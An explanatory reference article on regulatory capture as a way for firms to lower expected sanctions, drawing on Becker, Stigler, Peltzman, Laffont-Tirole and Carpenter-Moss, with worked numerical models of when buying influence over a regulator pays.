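# Regulatory capture as a way to remove future punishment

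## How penalties deter firms and what it means to capture a regulator

Regulatory capture happens when firms use their influence to shift a regulator's decisions lastingly toward their own interests and away from the public interest. Scholars have used the idea since the 1950s, mostly to explain why agencies set up to control an industry sometimes end up protecting it. Capture can also mean lighter punishment for firms. If the regulator stops looking for violations, or finds them and doesn't punish them, a firm risks little by breaking the rules for as long as the capture lasts.

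A regulator is a public body with legal power over an activity such as banking, mining or the sale of drugs. It writes detailed rules under the broad terms of a statute, inspects firms for compliance, and punishes violations, usually with fines. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which polices workplace safety, publishes its scale of fines. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Erin Gilmore, 2026) gives the maximum as $16,550 for a "serious" violation, roughly one that could kill or badly injure a worker, and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one.

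### The expected sanction

The standard account of how such fines affect behavior comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. A person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker used "crime" broadly, to include tax evasion, white-collar offenses and traffic violations, so the account also applies easily to a firm deciding whether to obey a safety rule.

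Let Y be the income from an offense, p the probability of punishment, and f the punishment converted into money. The expected utility of the offense is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a firm that is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average monetary outcome, this reduces to Y − pf. The expected sanction, pf, is the probability that a violation is punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. The firm complies when pf is larger than g, the amount it gains by violating the rule instead of complying.

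Suppose a construction firm can save $5,000 a year by leaving out the shoring that keeps its trench walls from collapsing, and has a 10 percent chance of being fined each year. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation is $16,550, so the expected fine is $1,655 a year, and the firm comes out $3,345 ahead on average by breaking the rule. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the chance of a fine above about 30 percent or the fine above $50,000. If OSHA treated the violation as willful and imposed the maximum fine for that category, the expected fine would be about $16,551, and the firm would buy the shoring.

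The probability and size of a penalty matter equally only to a risk-neutral offender. Becker showed that if the probability rises and the size falls by the same percentage, offenders who dislike risk become more likely to offend, and those who enjoy it become less likely to. Judges have long believed that certainty of punishment deters better than severity, and Becker pointed out that this belief, if true, implies that offenders like risk. A large company with hundreds of sites is probably close to risk-neutral, since no single fine of this size matters much to it.

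Becker also counted the cost of inspectors and courts. Because of that cost, the best policy leaves some offenses unpunished, and if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very harshly. OSHA catches few offenders, but a statute caps its fines. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US labor unions, calculated that the agency has enough federal inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. The average federal fine for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal year 2025, according to AFL-CIO figures in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. If inspectors picked workplaces at random and found one serious violation on every visit, the expected sanction would be about $24 a year. The real figure for a dangerous site is higher, because inspectors go first to places with deaths and complaints,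 and a firm that injures someone may also face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. But even a hundred times $24 is less than half of what the trench firm saves.

### Four places where influence can lower it

Becker's p is the probability that someone discovers a violation and the agency then decides to pursue it. A firm could use influence to lower its expected sanction at four points: detection, the decision to prosecute, the size of the fine, and the rule that makes the conduct a violation. The table starts from the case in which the trench firm complies, with a 10 percent chance of detection, certain prosecution if detected, and the maximum fine for a willful violation, and changes one factor at a time.

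| Point of influence | What changes | Expected sanction per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $16,551 |
| The rule | The agency rewrites the standard so that these trenches need no shoring | $0 |
| Detection | The chance of discovery drops from 10 to 3 percent | $4,965 |
| Prosecution | The agency pursues one in four of the violations it finds | $4,138 |
| Size of the penalty | The agency classes the violation as serious instead of willful | $1,655 |

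Any one of these changes brings the figure below $5,000, and the firm stops buying shoring. Smaller changes also compound quickly, because the last three quantities multiply. Halving detection, prosecution and the size of the fine together leaves an eighth of the original expected sanction, about $2,069, though an outsider watching only one of the three would see a moderate decline.

All four points appear in the AFL-CIO's complaints about current US policy. According to EHS Today, the federation says the administration has proposed removing dozens of safety standards, lost so many staff that it carries out fewer inspections, made no criminal referrals under the workplace-safety statute, and expanded the discounts on fines. Gilmore confirms that the discounts have grown. Since July 2025, employers with 11 to 25 workers can have a fine cut by 70 percent for their size, up from 60, and the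 reduction for a firm's past record has risen from 10 to 20 percent.

None of this shows by itself that the regulator has been captured. A captured regulator would lower expected sanctions, but they can also fall for other reasons. The AFL-CIO represents workers, who have a stake in strict enforcement, and the elected government that set the policy may simply believe that lighter enforcement is better.

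### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call regulation captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to the benefit of the firms it covers, and when those firms' own deliberate efforts are the cause. The shift can lie in the text of the law or in the way an agency applies it. From this definition they derive a test. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should:

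- state what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Capture differs from bribery, though people confuse the two. Harstad and Svensson (2011), in *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development*, model a firm that can obey a rule it dislikes, pay an official to ignore violations, or press the government for a looser rule. A bribe buys an exception, but once the firm has invested in reliance on it, the official can ask for more, which economists call a holdup problem. Capture changes how the agency decides in a general and lasting way, and it need not involve any crime. Bribes can be a means of capture, though Moss and Carpenter, in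 *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that in the United States unspoken exchanges, through campaign contributions or jobs for former officials, are almost certainly more typical.

Ordinary lobbying is an attempt to persuade, which can fail, or can succeed for good reasons. Regulators of complicated industries depend on firms for technical information. In a chapter of the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty uses a formal model to show that these regulators' decisions may favor industry even when they are doing their best for the public. The alternatives, banning the activity or leaving it unregulated, may be worse. Lobbying is evidence of capture only when the resulting policy is bad for the public.

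Loosening a bad rule is not capture if the change serves the public. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States removed regulations that had limited competition in air travel, trucking and long-distance telephone service. Philip Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of Carpenter and Moss's book, notes a consensus that the public gained from all three changes. Firms that had wanted to enter those markets also gained, but the policy moved toward the public interest, so the second condition for capture was not met. Carpenter and Moss add that deregulation through elections and legislation, which gives voters a chance to approve it, is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts on its own.

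Carpenter and Moss deliberately set a high standard for showing intent, accepting that they may miss some real cases. Motive alone does not meet it. Their best-known example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to come to favor the railroads.

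A policy can benefit industry without the regulator having been captured. Fines under US law normally rise each year with inflation, an adjustment that Congress strengthened in 2015 to preserve what OSHA calls their "deterrent effect". They did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price index for October 2025, and the statute allows no substitute. The real value of the fines fell slightly for every employer subject to them, without anyone having to lobby for it.

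Some seemingly obvious cases of capture are also disputed. Some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, took bribes and lavish gifts from the companies they regulated. Christopher Carrigan, another contributor to the book, nevertheless argues that the agency's preference for energy production over caution reflected broad public support and the conflicting aims legislators had given it, not the bribes.

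The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. Carpenter and Moss mention two candidates, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, without choosing between them. In the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a practical shortcut, using statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for enforcement. If a statute requires safe trenches and the agency stops checking them, the departure is visible without any theory of the common good. It works badly when the industry has shaped the statute, because the standard then already reflects the industry's influence.

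Wallach doubts that the full test is usable. The editors themselves say that even their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled US airline routes and fares, falls short of it. Wallach also finds that some chapters in the book diagnose capture without saying what the public interest was, and suspects that people like the word "capture" because it lets them turn a policy disagreement into an accusation of bad faith. This is a fair warning about how people use the term, but a weaker objection to the test, which requires accusers to make the argument that Wallach says they skip.

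### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture also comes in degrees. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency, and weak when the regulation still does more good than harm but less good than it could. In Moss and Carpenter's inequality, capture is strong if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss due to capture, fall below the minimum that makes a regulation worth having. If the benefits are $100 million, the costs $60 million and the minimum zero, capture that wastes $25 million is weak because $15 million of net benefit remains. Capture that wastes $50 million is strong because it leaves a net loss of $10 million.

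Whether capture is strong or weak depends as much on the regulation as on the industry's influence. An industry may dominate an agency whose rules are so valuable that the public still gains from them, while a little influence can make a barely worthwhile rule do more harm than good. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured. They base this on case studies, mainly of US agencies. Strong capture may look rare partly because their test is so hard to pass that few cases of any kind would meet it.

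Older writers on capture worried about too much regulation. George Stigler, whose 1971 article made the idea famous among economists, argued that an industry acquires regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe the opposite, which they call corrosive capture, in which organized firms get an agency to write, apply or enforce regulation more weakly than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. The firms then face lower costs and fewer penalties. One plausible example they give is a set of rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally supervised banks and thrifts. A bank may also choose its legal form to fall under the least demanding regulator.

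The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, writing in the same volume, suggests retiring the word "capture" because firms now mostly try to weaken regulators rather than control them to suppress competition. Moss and Carpenter agree that this change has happened but keep the word, with a broader definition. The remedy depends on the kind of capture. Where an industry has used regulation to shut out rivals, abolishing the regulation may cure the problem, but where it has weakened the regulation, abolition would complete the damage. Strong corrosive capture calls for a new agency or a new set of rules. All four ways of lowering the expected sanction count as corrosive capture when an industry's influence brings them about against the public interest.

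Corrosive capture can save a firm money for years, but a firm values a saving next year less than the same saving now, which economists call discounting. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of $1 received next period. At a factor of 0.9, the trench firm's $5,000 is worth $4,500 today if it arrives in a year and $4,050 if it arrives in two. A more patient firm has a higher factor.

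## Why an industry can win over its regulator

A firm needs the cooperation of legislators, agency heads or inspectors to lower its expected sanction. In a democracy, these people answer, at least indirectly, to a public that far outnumbers any industry. The best-known explanation of why they cooperate anyway comes from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which applied supply and demand to regulation. Most economists then assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly. Stigler and Claire Friedland had earlier found no sign that regulating electric utilities lowered their prices, and Stigler wanted to know why a policy that failed at its stated purpose would persist.

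### What an industry can get from the state

Stigler started from the fact that a government can tax people and firms and order them to act without their consent, which no private party may lawfully do. An industry would benefit from directing some of this power, so he proposed to study regulation as a good that industries demand and political parties supply. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that covers it, and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit.

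In Stigler's account, industries seek four things: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. Cash subsidies attract newcomers, and unless the industry can limit the list of recipients, each newcomer takes a share. Stigler used this to explain the US oil import quotas of his day, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share that money with every new refinery.

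Restricting entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Interstate trucking companies needed a federal license, and the number of licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew greatly. Industries also seek controls on substitutes, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine. Price-fixing matters even in an industry closed to new firms. A trucking company could add trucks under its existing license, so without fixed rates, competition among license holders would have eliminated their gains.

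Firms rarely get these benefits in the form they would choose. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. For example, the original oil quotas gave the smallest refineries 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8 percent. Official procedures are also slow and expensive. Outsiders influence decisions too, which is why small towns received television channels that the industry would have placed elsewhere.

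### Why a small group beats a large one

Stigler thought voters would reject the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote, but they never get one. In a market, only travelers choose between the train and the plane, and each chooses when they need to make a trip. A political decision binds everyone at once, so everyone has to take part at the same time, which is too burdensome to do often. Voters therefore hand hundreds of issues to one representative and have little reason to study any of them. The quotas cost $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 for each of about 200 million Americans. Few people would read up on oil policy to save $25, let alone organize a campaign, while a single refiner might have millions at stake.

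A representative who refuses favors to ten large industries gives each of them a reason to help elect a more obliging successor, while the voters who benefit from the refusal hardly notice it. A candidate cannot build a majority from voters who each mildly oppose a different policy, such as farm subsidies, oil quotas or unnecessary navy shipyards. Parties also need resources between elections, which industries provide through campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can properly send business to a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician.

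Small groups are also easier to organize. A firm benefits from a favorable law whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay. This free-rider problem is easier to overcome when there are fewer firms, an argument that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson. Very small industries do badly, however, because some of the cost of getting a law passed is the same whatever the industry's size. An industry is in the strongest position when it has few members, each with a large stake, and enough money in total to cover that fixed cost.

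### The test on truck weights

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and in some states the railroads clearly influenced the rules. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

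He expected higher weight limits in states where farms had many trucks, because the farm lobby would insist on them. He also expected them where the average railroad haul was long, because trucks competed poorly over long distances and the railroads would object less, and where more of the highways had a good surface, because the public would worry less about damage. For four-wheel trucks, in 48 states, all three variables had the expected sign and were statistically significant. Together they accounted for half of the variation between states (R² = 0.502), and an extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, in 46 states, the fit was poorer (R² = 0.243) and road quality was no longer significant.

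In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, a largely sympathetic review, Carrigan and Coglianese report a damaging objection from Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Thinly populated states tend to have long rail hauls, because goods travel farther to reach people, and heavy trucks on their emptier roads endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have set the same truck weight limits. This seriously weakens the evidence, because the length of the rail haul is the variable that ties the limits to the railroads.

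Stigler's second test, which gave weaker evidence, examined whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it had more members or if more of them lived in large cities, where they could organize more easily. He looked at 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, and called the results "not robust", since more than half of the coefficients were insignificant. Even the significant ones fit a public-interest explanation, in which states license a trade first where the most people use it. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) judged the economists' account of capture the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both its theory and its evidence.

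### How far the claim reaches

Critics have also objected to the words "as a rule". In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues collect essays by scholars who still disagree about them. In one, Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls the claim false. He lists rules that regulated firms fought, including a 2014 requirement for rearview cameras in new cars, which the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year.

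Carrigan and Coglianese answer that Stigler's text is milder than his slogan. He wrote that large industries do not always get what they want and recognized that other industries can defend themselves. The economist Sam Peltzman gives a better reply in the same collection. He argues that industries often resist the creation of a regulator, as they resisted the labor laws of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s, but that once the agency exists, they have the strongest reason to learn how it works and to press it for what they want. On this reading, Stigler's theory explains the operation of regulation well but its origins poorly. Penalties are mostly decided after the agency exists, so an industry can lose the fight over a safety statute and still win many of the decisions about inspections and fines.

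Carpenter makes a different objection, that large old firms can gain from regulation without influencing the regulator, because an honest regulator learns from experience. A drug agency knows more about a company that has sent it 50 applications than about one sending its first, and it may reasonably treat the familiar company with less suspicion. Stigler advised economists to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, which could lead them to conclude wrongly that the old firms' gain was probably the purpose.

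### The politician's balance

In 1976 Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model with two sides. A politician sets the price an industry may charge and wants as much political support as possible. Support, M, rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as the price, P, goes up for consumers. Since profit itself depends on the price, the politician keeps raising the price until

(gain in M per dollar of π) × (gain in π per dollar of P) = (loss in M per dollar of P).

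A monopolist would choose the price that maximizes profit, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing but still benefits consumers. The politician therefore always sets the price below the monopoly price.

Suppose consumers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to produce. Competition would bring the price down to $20. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Suppose a politician sets the price, and the industry is better organized than its consumers, so the politician gets 1.5 times as much support from a dollar of profit as from a dollar saved by consumers. Raising the price from $20 to $21 gives the industry $79 and costs consumers $79.50, so the politician gains support. Raising it from $59 to $60 gives the industry $1 and costs consumers $40.50, so the politician loses support. Support is highest at $40, where the industry earns $1,200,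 three-quarters of the monopoly profit, and consumers are $1,400 worse off than under competition. If a dollar brought the same support from either side, the politician would leave the price at $20.

In this model, even an industry that dominates politics gives up some of what it wants. The model also suggests that a regulation might disappear if consumers gain political weight or the industry's profits shrink for other reasons, because the politician may no longer benefit from keeping it.

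### Deregulation as a test

The deregulation of air travel and trucking, most of which Congress enacted between 1978 and 1980, tested Stigler's theory that firms win regulation for their own benefit. He had used both industries as examples and had not foreseen that they might lose that regulation.

In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers on a plan to let railroads and trucking companies compete. The time seemed right because the largest railroad, the Penn Central, had just filed for bankruptcy. Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting at the White House. He said that most of the 435 members had some truckers and a local of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, in their districts, and that the lobbying had frightened many of them. The administration dropped the plan. In 1975 Ford, by then president,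 told his economists that he wanted a bill within 18 months. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 agenda.

Peltzman's explanation is that the old arrangement had become a political liability. Inflation was high, so politicians wanted to point to falling freight prices. The government had taken over the Penn Central, and Congress was covering losses that reached several billion dollars. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) compared the theory with these events and kept its premise that politicians, like other people, pursue their own interests.

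This fits the railroads well, since regulation no longer earned them much. It fits the truckers less well, because they and their unionized workers were the main beneficiaries of the old rules and had lobbied hard to keep them. Also, if a shift in political weight can account for both a regulation and its removal, the theory will fit almost any history and predict very little. Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins and ends. The trucking case does at least show that a long-lasting political favor can end quickly. Federal control of trucking dated from 1935 and fell within about five years of Ford's change of mind.

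### The agency that can hide evidence

Stigler treated "the state" as a single seller, which Carrigan and Coglianese consider one of the main weaknesses of his account. A legislature passes the law, but an agency applies it and knows far more about the firms than the legislature does. Laffont and Tirole built a model around this difference in knowledge in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in revised form in 1991. *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field, uses a similar model to examine how influence works.

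The model has a firm, Congress, and an agency that investigates the firm for Congress. The firm, say a power company, is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Congress pays the firm's costs plus a fee, and wants to pay as little as it can. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's type. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing. Before the agency reports, the firm can offer it something in exchange for hiding proof.

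A regulator's silence is worth money to an efficient firm because the firm profits from passing as an inefficient one. Suppose the efficient firm's cost per unit starts $2 lower, and cutting the cost by e dollars takes managers an effort worth e²/2 million dollars. To get even an inefficient firm to cut its cost by $6, Congress has to pay $18 million for the effort. An efficient firm can claim to be inefficient and reach the same cost with a cut of only $4. That takes $8 million of effort, and the firm keeps the other $10 million, a surplus economists call a rent. If Congress had proof that the firm was efficient, it would pay only for the effort needed, and the rent would vanish. The firm would therefore pay up to $10 million to keep the proof hidden.

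Not all of that money reaches the agency. Bribes can lead to prison, and officials may value favors at less than they cost to provide. Laffont and Tirole, like Moss and Carpenter, think that hopes of a later job are much more common than cash. Let 1 + λ be what the firm spends to give the agency $1 worth of benefit, and let Φ be the firm's rent. The most the agency can receive for its silence is then Φ/(1 + λ). If Congress pays the agency s₁ when it reports proof and s₀ when it reports nothing, silence costs the agency s₁ − s₀. The agency has no reason to collude when

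s₁ − s₀ ≥ Φ/(1 + λ).

With a rent of $10 million and λ equal to 1, a reward of $5 million for reporting is enough to keep the agency from accepting the industry's offer. If stricter laws against bribery and favors raised λ to 4, a reward of $2 million would be enough. If the agency's pay does not depend on what it reports, s₁ equals s₀, and in this model the agency gains by accepting any offer.

Congress can also reduce what the firm has to lose. Suppose it asks an inefficient firm for a cut of only $4 and pays it $8 million. An efficient firm posing as inefficient could make that cut with $2 million of effort, so its rent falls to $6 million. The reward can then fall from $5 million to $3 million. But an inefficient firm makes less effort, so costs and prices are higher. Laffont and Tirole prove that the best policy combines a reward with weaker incentives to cut costs than Congress would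 otherwise offer. The efficient firm's rent is then smaller than if it could not bribe the agency.

Under the best policy, nobody pays a bribe. The harm comes from the rules Congress has adopted to prevent bribery, so an investigator who looked only for payments would miss it. Laffont and Tirole compare the collusion that actually happens to the tip of an iceberg.

In their model, the agency can only hide information, so the only groups with influence are those that gain when Congress does not know the truth. Customers who want more output at a lower price prefer that the truth come out, so they have no influence even if they organize. People who live near a polluting plant do have influence, because an uninformed Congress settles for less output, which means less pollution. They too would pay the agency to stay silent, and giving them more power increases the firm's rent. In Peltzman's model,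 the pressures of opposing groups partly cancel, but here the firm and its neighbors can make the same problem worse even though their aims are quite different.

The remedy depends on Congress wanting the truth. Laffont and Tirole admit that this assumption is an oversimplification, since interest groups influence members of Congress too. If an industry has won over the legislators who would have to fund the reward, Stigler's argument applies to Congress as well as to the regulator.

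### Protection from punishment

A firm that breaks safety rules can also try to win over the inspector who catches it. An inspector who finds an unshored trench may be the only person with evidence of the violation, and the firm would like to keep that evidence hidden. Suppose the violation would bring the maximum fine for a willful offense, and each dollar of benefit to the inspector costs the firm two dollars. The inspector would then need a reward of at least half the fine, $82,757, for reporting to pay as well as silence. An inspector on a fixed salary gets no such reward, so only conscience and the fear of getting caught discourage a deal.

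Most of the firms Stigler described wanted regulation that protected them from competitors. Firms that want protection from punishment seek weaker regulation, through what is called corrosive capture. But if a regulator is lenient with everyone, newcomers benefit too, and competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers. Stigler saw the same problem with cash subsidies. A firm gains most from leniency that its rivals do not share, or from leniency in an industry that few others can enter.

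## When one payment for influence is worth more than the penalties it removes

A firm usually pays for influence before it benefits. It hires lobbyists or wins over officials this year, and the lighter enforcement that follows may last one year or thirty. As when buying a machine, the firm compares the price with the present value of everything the purchase will bring in later.

### The value of a captured regulator

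The calculation below uses a simple model made for this reference. A firm can gain g each period by breaking a rule. Under normal enforcement, the expected sanction is larger than g, so the firm complies and earns 0. If the firm pays an influence outlay, K, it can capture the regulator and lower the expected sanction to s. It then breaks the rule and pays upkeep, m, each period to keep its influence. Its surplus in a captured period is g − s − m.

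After each period the influence collapses with probability h, the reversal rate. Normal enforcement then returns, the firm goes back to complying and earning 0, and it pays a look-back penalty, F, for the violations it committed during the capture. If the influence survives, the firm is in the same position as before. Let V be the value of that position and d the discount factor. Then

V = (g − s − m) + d × [(1 − h) × V − h × F].

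The brackets contain what the firm can expect next period, which is V if the influence survives and a loss of F if it collapses. Collecting the terms in V on the left gives V × (1 − d(1 − h)) = g − s − m − d·h·F, and so

V = (g − s − m − d·h·F) / (1 − d(1 − h)).

The firm invests when V exceeds K. This result depends on several assumptions:

- The firm is risk-neutral and knows every quantity in the formula, and none of them changes over time.
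- Paying K captures the regulator immediately and with certainty.
- The reversal rate is the same however long the capture has lasted, however much harm the violations do and however much the firm spends on upkeep.
- The look-back penalty is the same after one year of capture as after twenty.
- Rivals do not share the leniency, and no opposing group spends money to end it.
- The firm does not invest a second time after a reversal.

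Suppose a period is a year and all amounts are in thousands of dollars. The firm gains 10 a year by violating. Its expected sanction is normally 15, but capture lowers that to 3 and costs 1 a year to maintain, so the surplus is 6 a year. The table shows what capture is worth in five cases and whether the firm would pay 30 for it.

| Reversal rate (h) | Look-back penalty (F) | Discount factor (d) | Value of capture (V) | Invests at K = 30? |
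|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (permanent) | 0 | 0.95 | 120 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 41.4 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 25 | No |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.95 | 15.2 | No |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 21.4 | No |

A 10 percent yearly chance of reversal removes almost two-thirds of the value of permanent capture. For a patient firm, 60 percent of that value comes after the tenth year, and by then the capture will probably have been reversed. At a price of 30, the firm breaks even when the yearly chance of reversal is about 15.8 percent, which means capture lasts a little over six years on average.

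Capture removes 12 a year in expected sanctions but is worth only 6 a year to the firm. Without capture, the firm would comply and pay no sanctions, so it gains only the freedom to break the rule, which is worth at most the 10 a year it makes from doing so. If the normal expected sanction were only 8, the firm would violate the rule anyway and earn 2 a year. Capture would then add 4 a year instead of 6, and its value would fall to 27.6, so the firm would not pay 30 for it. Capturing a regulator strict enough to deter violations is therefore worth more to the firm than capturing a weak one.

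A small look-back penalty is enough to discourage this firm. At a reversal rate of 0.1, it stops investing once F exceeds about 17.4, which is little more than one year's normal expected sanction, even though the average capture lasts ten years. But if the firm has already bought influence, the penalty makes it spend more to defend that influence, because a reversal would make it lose both V and F. That loss is 41.4 with no look-back penalty and 55.2 with a penalty of 40.

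The assumption that the firm invests only once affects its profit but not the condition for investing. If the firm could buy influence again for 30 after every reversal, its total profit would be 33, compared with 11.4 from a single purchase. The condition would be the same because the firm would face the same choice after each reversal as at the start.

### Why patient firms invest

Patience normally supports compliance, because the gain from a violation comes at once and the punishment comes later. Suppose a firm would gain 10 from a violation, and an honest regulator would take two years to punish it, with an expected sanction of 15. A firm with an annual discount factor of 0.95 values that sanction today at 13.5 and complies. A firm with a factor of 0.8 values it at 9.6 and violates.

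Capture reverses this result. Without it, both firms comply if the regulator punishes promptly. Suppose each firm can buy influence for 30, with a reversal rate of 0.1 and no look-back penalty. Capture is then worth 41.4 to the patient firm, which buys influence and starts to violate, but only 21.4 to the impatient firm, which keeps complying. The cost comes first and the benefits later, so the firm that cares more about the future ends up breaking the rule.

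At a price of 30, patience still raises the value of capture, V, even though a patient firm also gives more weight to a future look-back penalty. The formula implies that a higher discount factor raises V whenever V is larger than one year's surplus, which is 6 here, and no firm would pay 30 for something worth less than 6. Without a look-back penalty, the discount factor d and the yearly probability of reversal h affect V only through the product d(1 − h). A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 that expects a reversal with probability 0.2 a year therefore values capture as much as a firm with a discount factor of 0.76 that expects it to last forever.

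Patience can also help a firm obtain influence. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021) models a firm that deals with a long series of regulatory experts, each of whom works for the agency briefly and can hide evidence that a product is dangerous. The firm can promise a lenient expert a well-paid job, but no court would enforce the promise, and the firm could save money by breaking it once the expert has hidden the evidence. It keeps its word only if it cares enough about how later experts will treat it. If the firm is impatient, or meets the agency only once, the expert has no reason to believe the promise and so reports honestly.

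### Violating first and buying protection later

A firm that cannot raise 30 in advance might start violating the rules under normal enforcement and use the proceeds to buy protection. It then has to capture the regulator before the regulator punishes it.

Suppose punishment occurs at a constant rate a, and capture occurs independently at a constant rate b. In a short time t, the chance of punishment is about a × t and the chance of capture is about b × t, so the chance that either happens is about (a + b) × t. Capture therefore comes first with probability b / (a + b).

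If punishment takes four years on average, a is 0.25. A firm that needs eight years on average to capture the regulator has a b of 0.125 and succeeds one time in three. A firm that needs two years has a b of 0.5 and succeeds two times in three. If the regulator cut its average time to punish from four years to two, the faster firm's chance of success would drop from two-thirds to one-half.

The firm should try only if the expected gain from capture exceeds its losses while it waits. Each year it faces a normal expected sanction of 15, from a one-in-four chance of a fine of 60. It gains 10 a year from violating, so it loses 5 a year on average. It also has a yearly chance b of reaching a position worth 11.4, the value of capture minus its price. Violating is therefore worthwhile if b × 11.4 is more than 5, which requires capture within about 2.3 years on average. A firm that needs two years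 should violate, but one that needs eight should comply. A firm that already has the money does better to pay at once, since it gets the 11.4 without the risk.

Constant rates suit a firm that is waiting for an opportunity, such as a vacancy at the top of the agency, but a firm that is saving for the payment needs a definite amount of time. If it sets aside the whole 10 a year, it takes three years to collect 30, and its chance of escaping punishment for that long is about 47 percent. A firm that gained twice as much would need 18 months and would have a 69 percent chance. More lucrative violations therefore make a firm more likely to buy protection before it is punished, unless they also attract inspectors sooner.

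### What sets the price of influence

The price of 30 in these examples is arbitrary. The best evidence that an up-front cost exists comes from "The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying" (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, 2014), which followed 3,260 publicly traded US firms from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent of these firms lobbied in any of those years, but a firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next. Firms that had lobbied the year before accounted for 96 percent of lobbying spending in a typical year.

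They explain this persistence with a model in which a firm pays a one-time cost when it starts to lobby, to find lobbyists, teach them its business, and identify its allies and opponents. It then keeps lobbying even in years when it has little to gain, because it would have to pay that cost again to restart. In the worked example, a firm with no profitable violation this year would still pay upkeep of 1 to avoid paying the entry cost of 30 again. Lobbying may also become more effective with experience. After controlling for firm size and other characteristics, Kerr and colleagues estimated that having lobbied the year before raised a firm's probability of lobbying by 44 to 65 percentage points, depending on the method. Their estimate combines the entry cost with the gains from experience, so it gives no dollar figure for either.

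A 2004 change in immigration law provided a more direct test. The yearly limit on H-1B visas, which let US firms hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. The date had been in the law for years, so the firms' reactions could not have caused the change. Among 171 large firms with many patents, the share that lobbied on skilled immigration rose from 6 to 12 percent in a year. Every firm that lobbied on it in 2004 had already lobbied on something in 2003. Firms that depended heavily on these visas but had never lobbied mostly still didn't, while some firms that hardly used the visas lobbied on the issue because they were lobbying already. This is hard to explain without a substantial upfront cost to start lobbying.

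Influence also seems to carry over from one subject to another, since 60 percent of lobbying firms changed their list of issues from one year to the next. One outlay may therefore weaken the enforcement of several rules. Suppose the reversal rate is 0.2, so that influence over one rule is worth 25, less than its price of 30. If the same outlay and upkeep also covered a second, identical rule, the influence would be worth 54.2.

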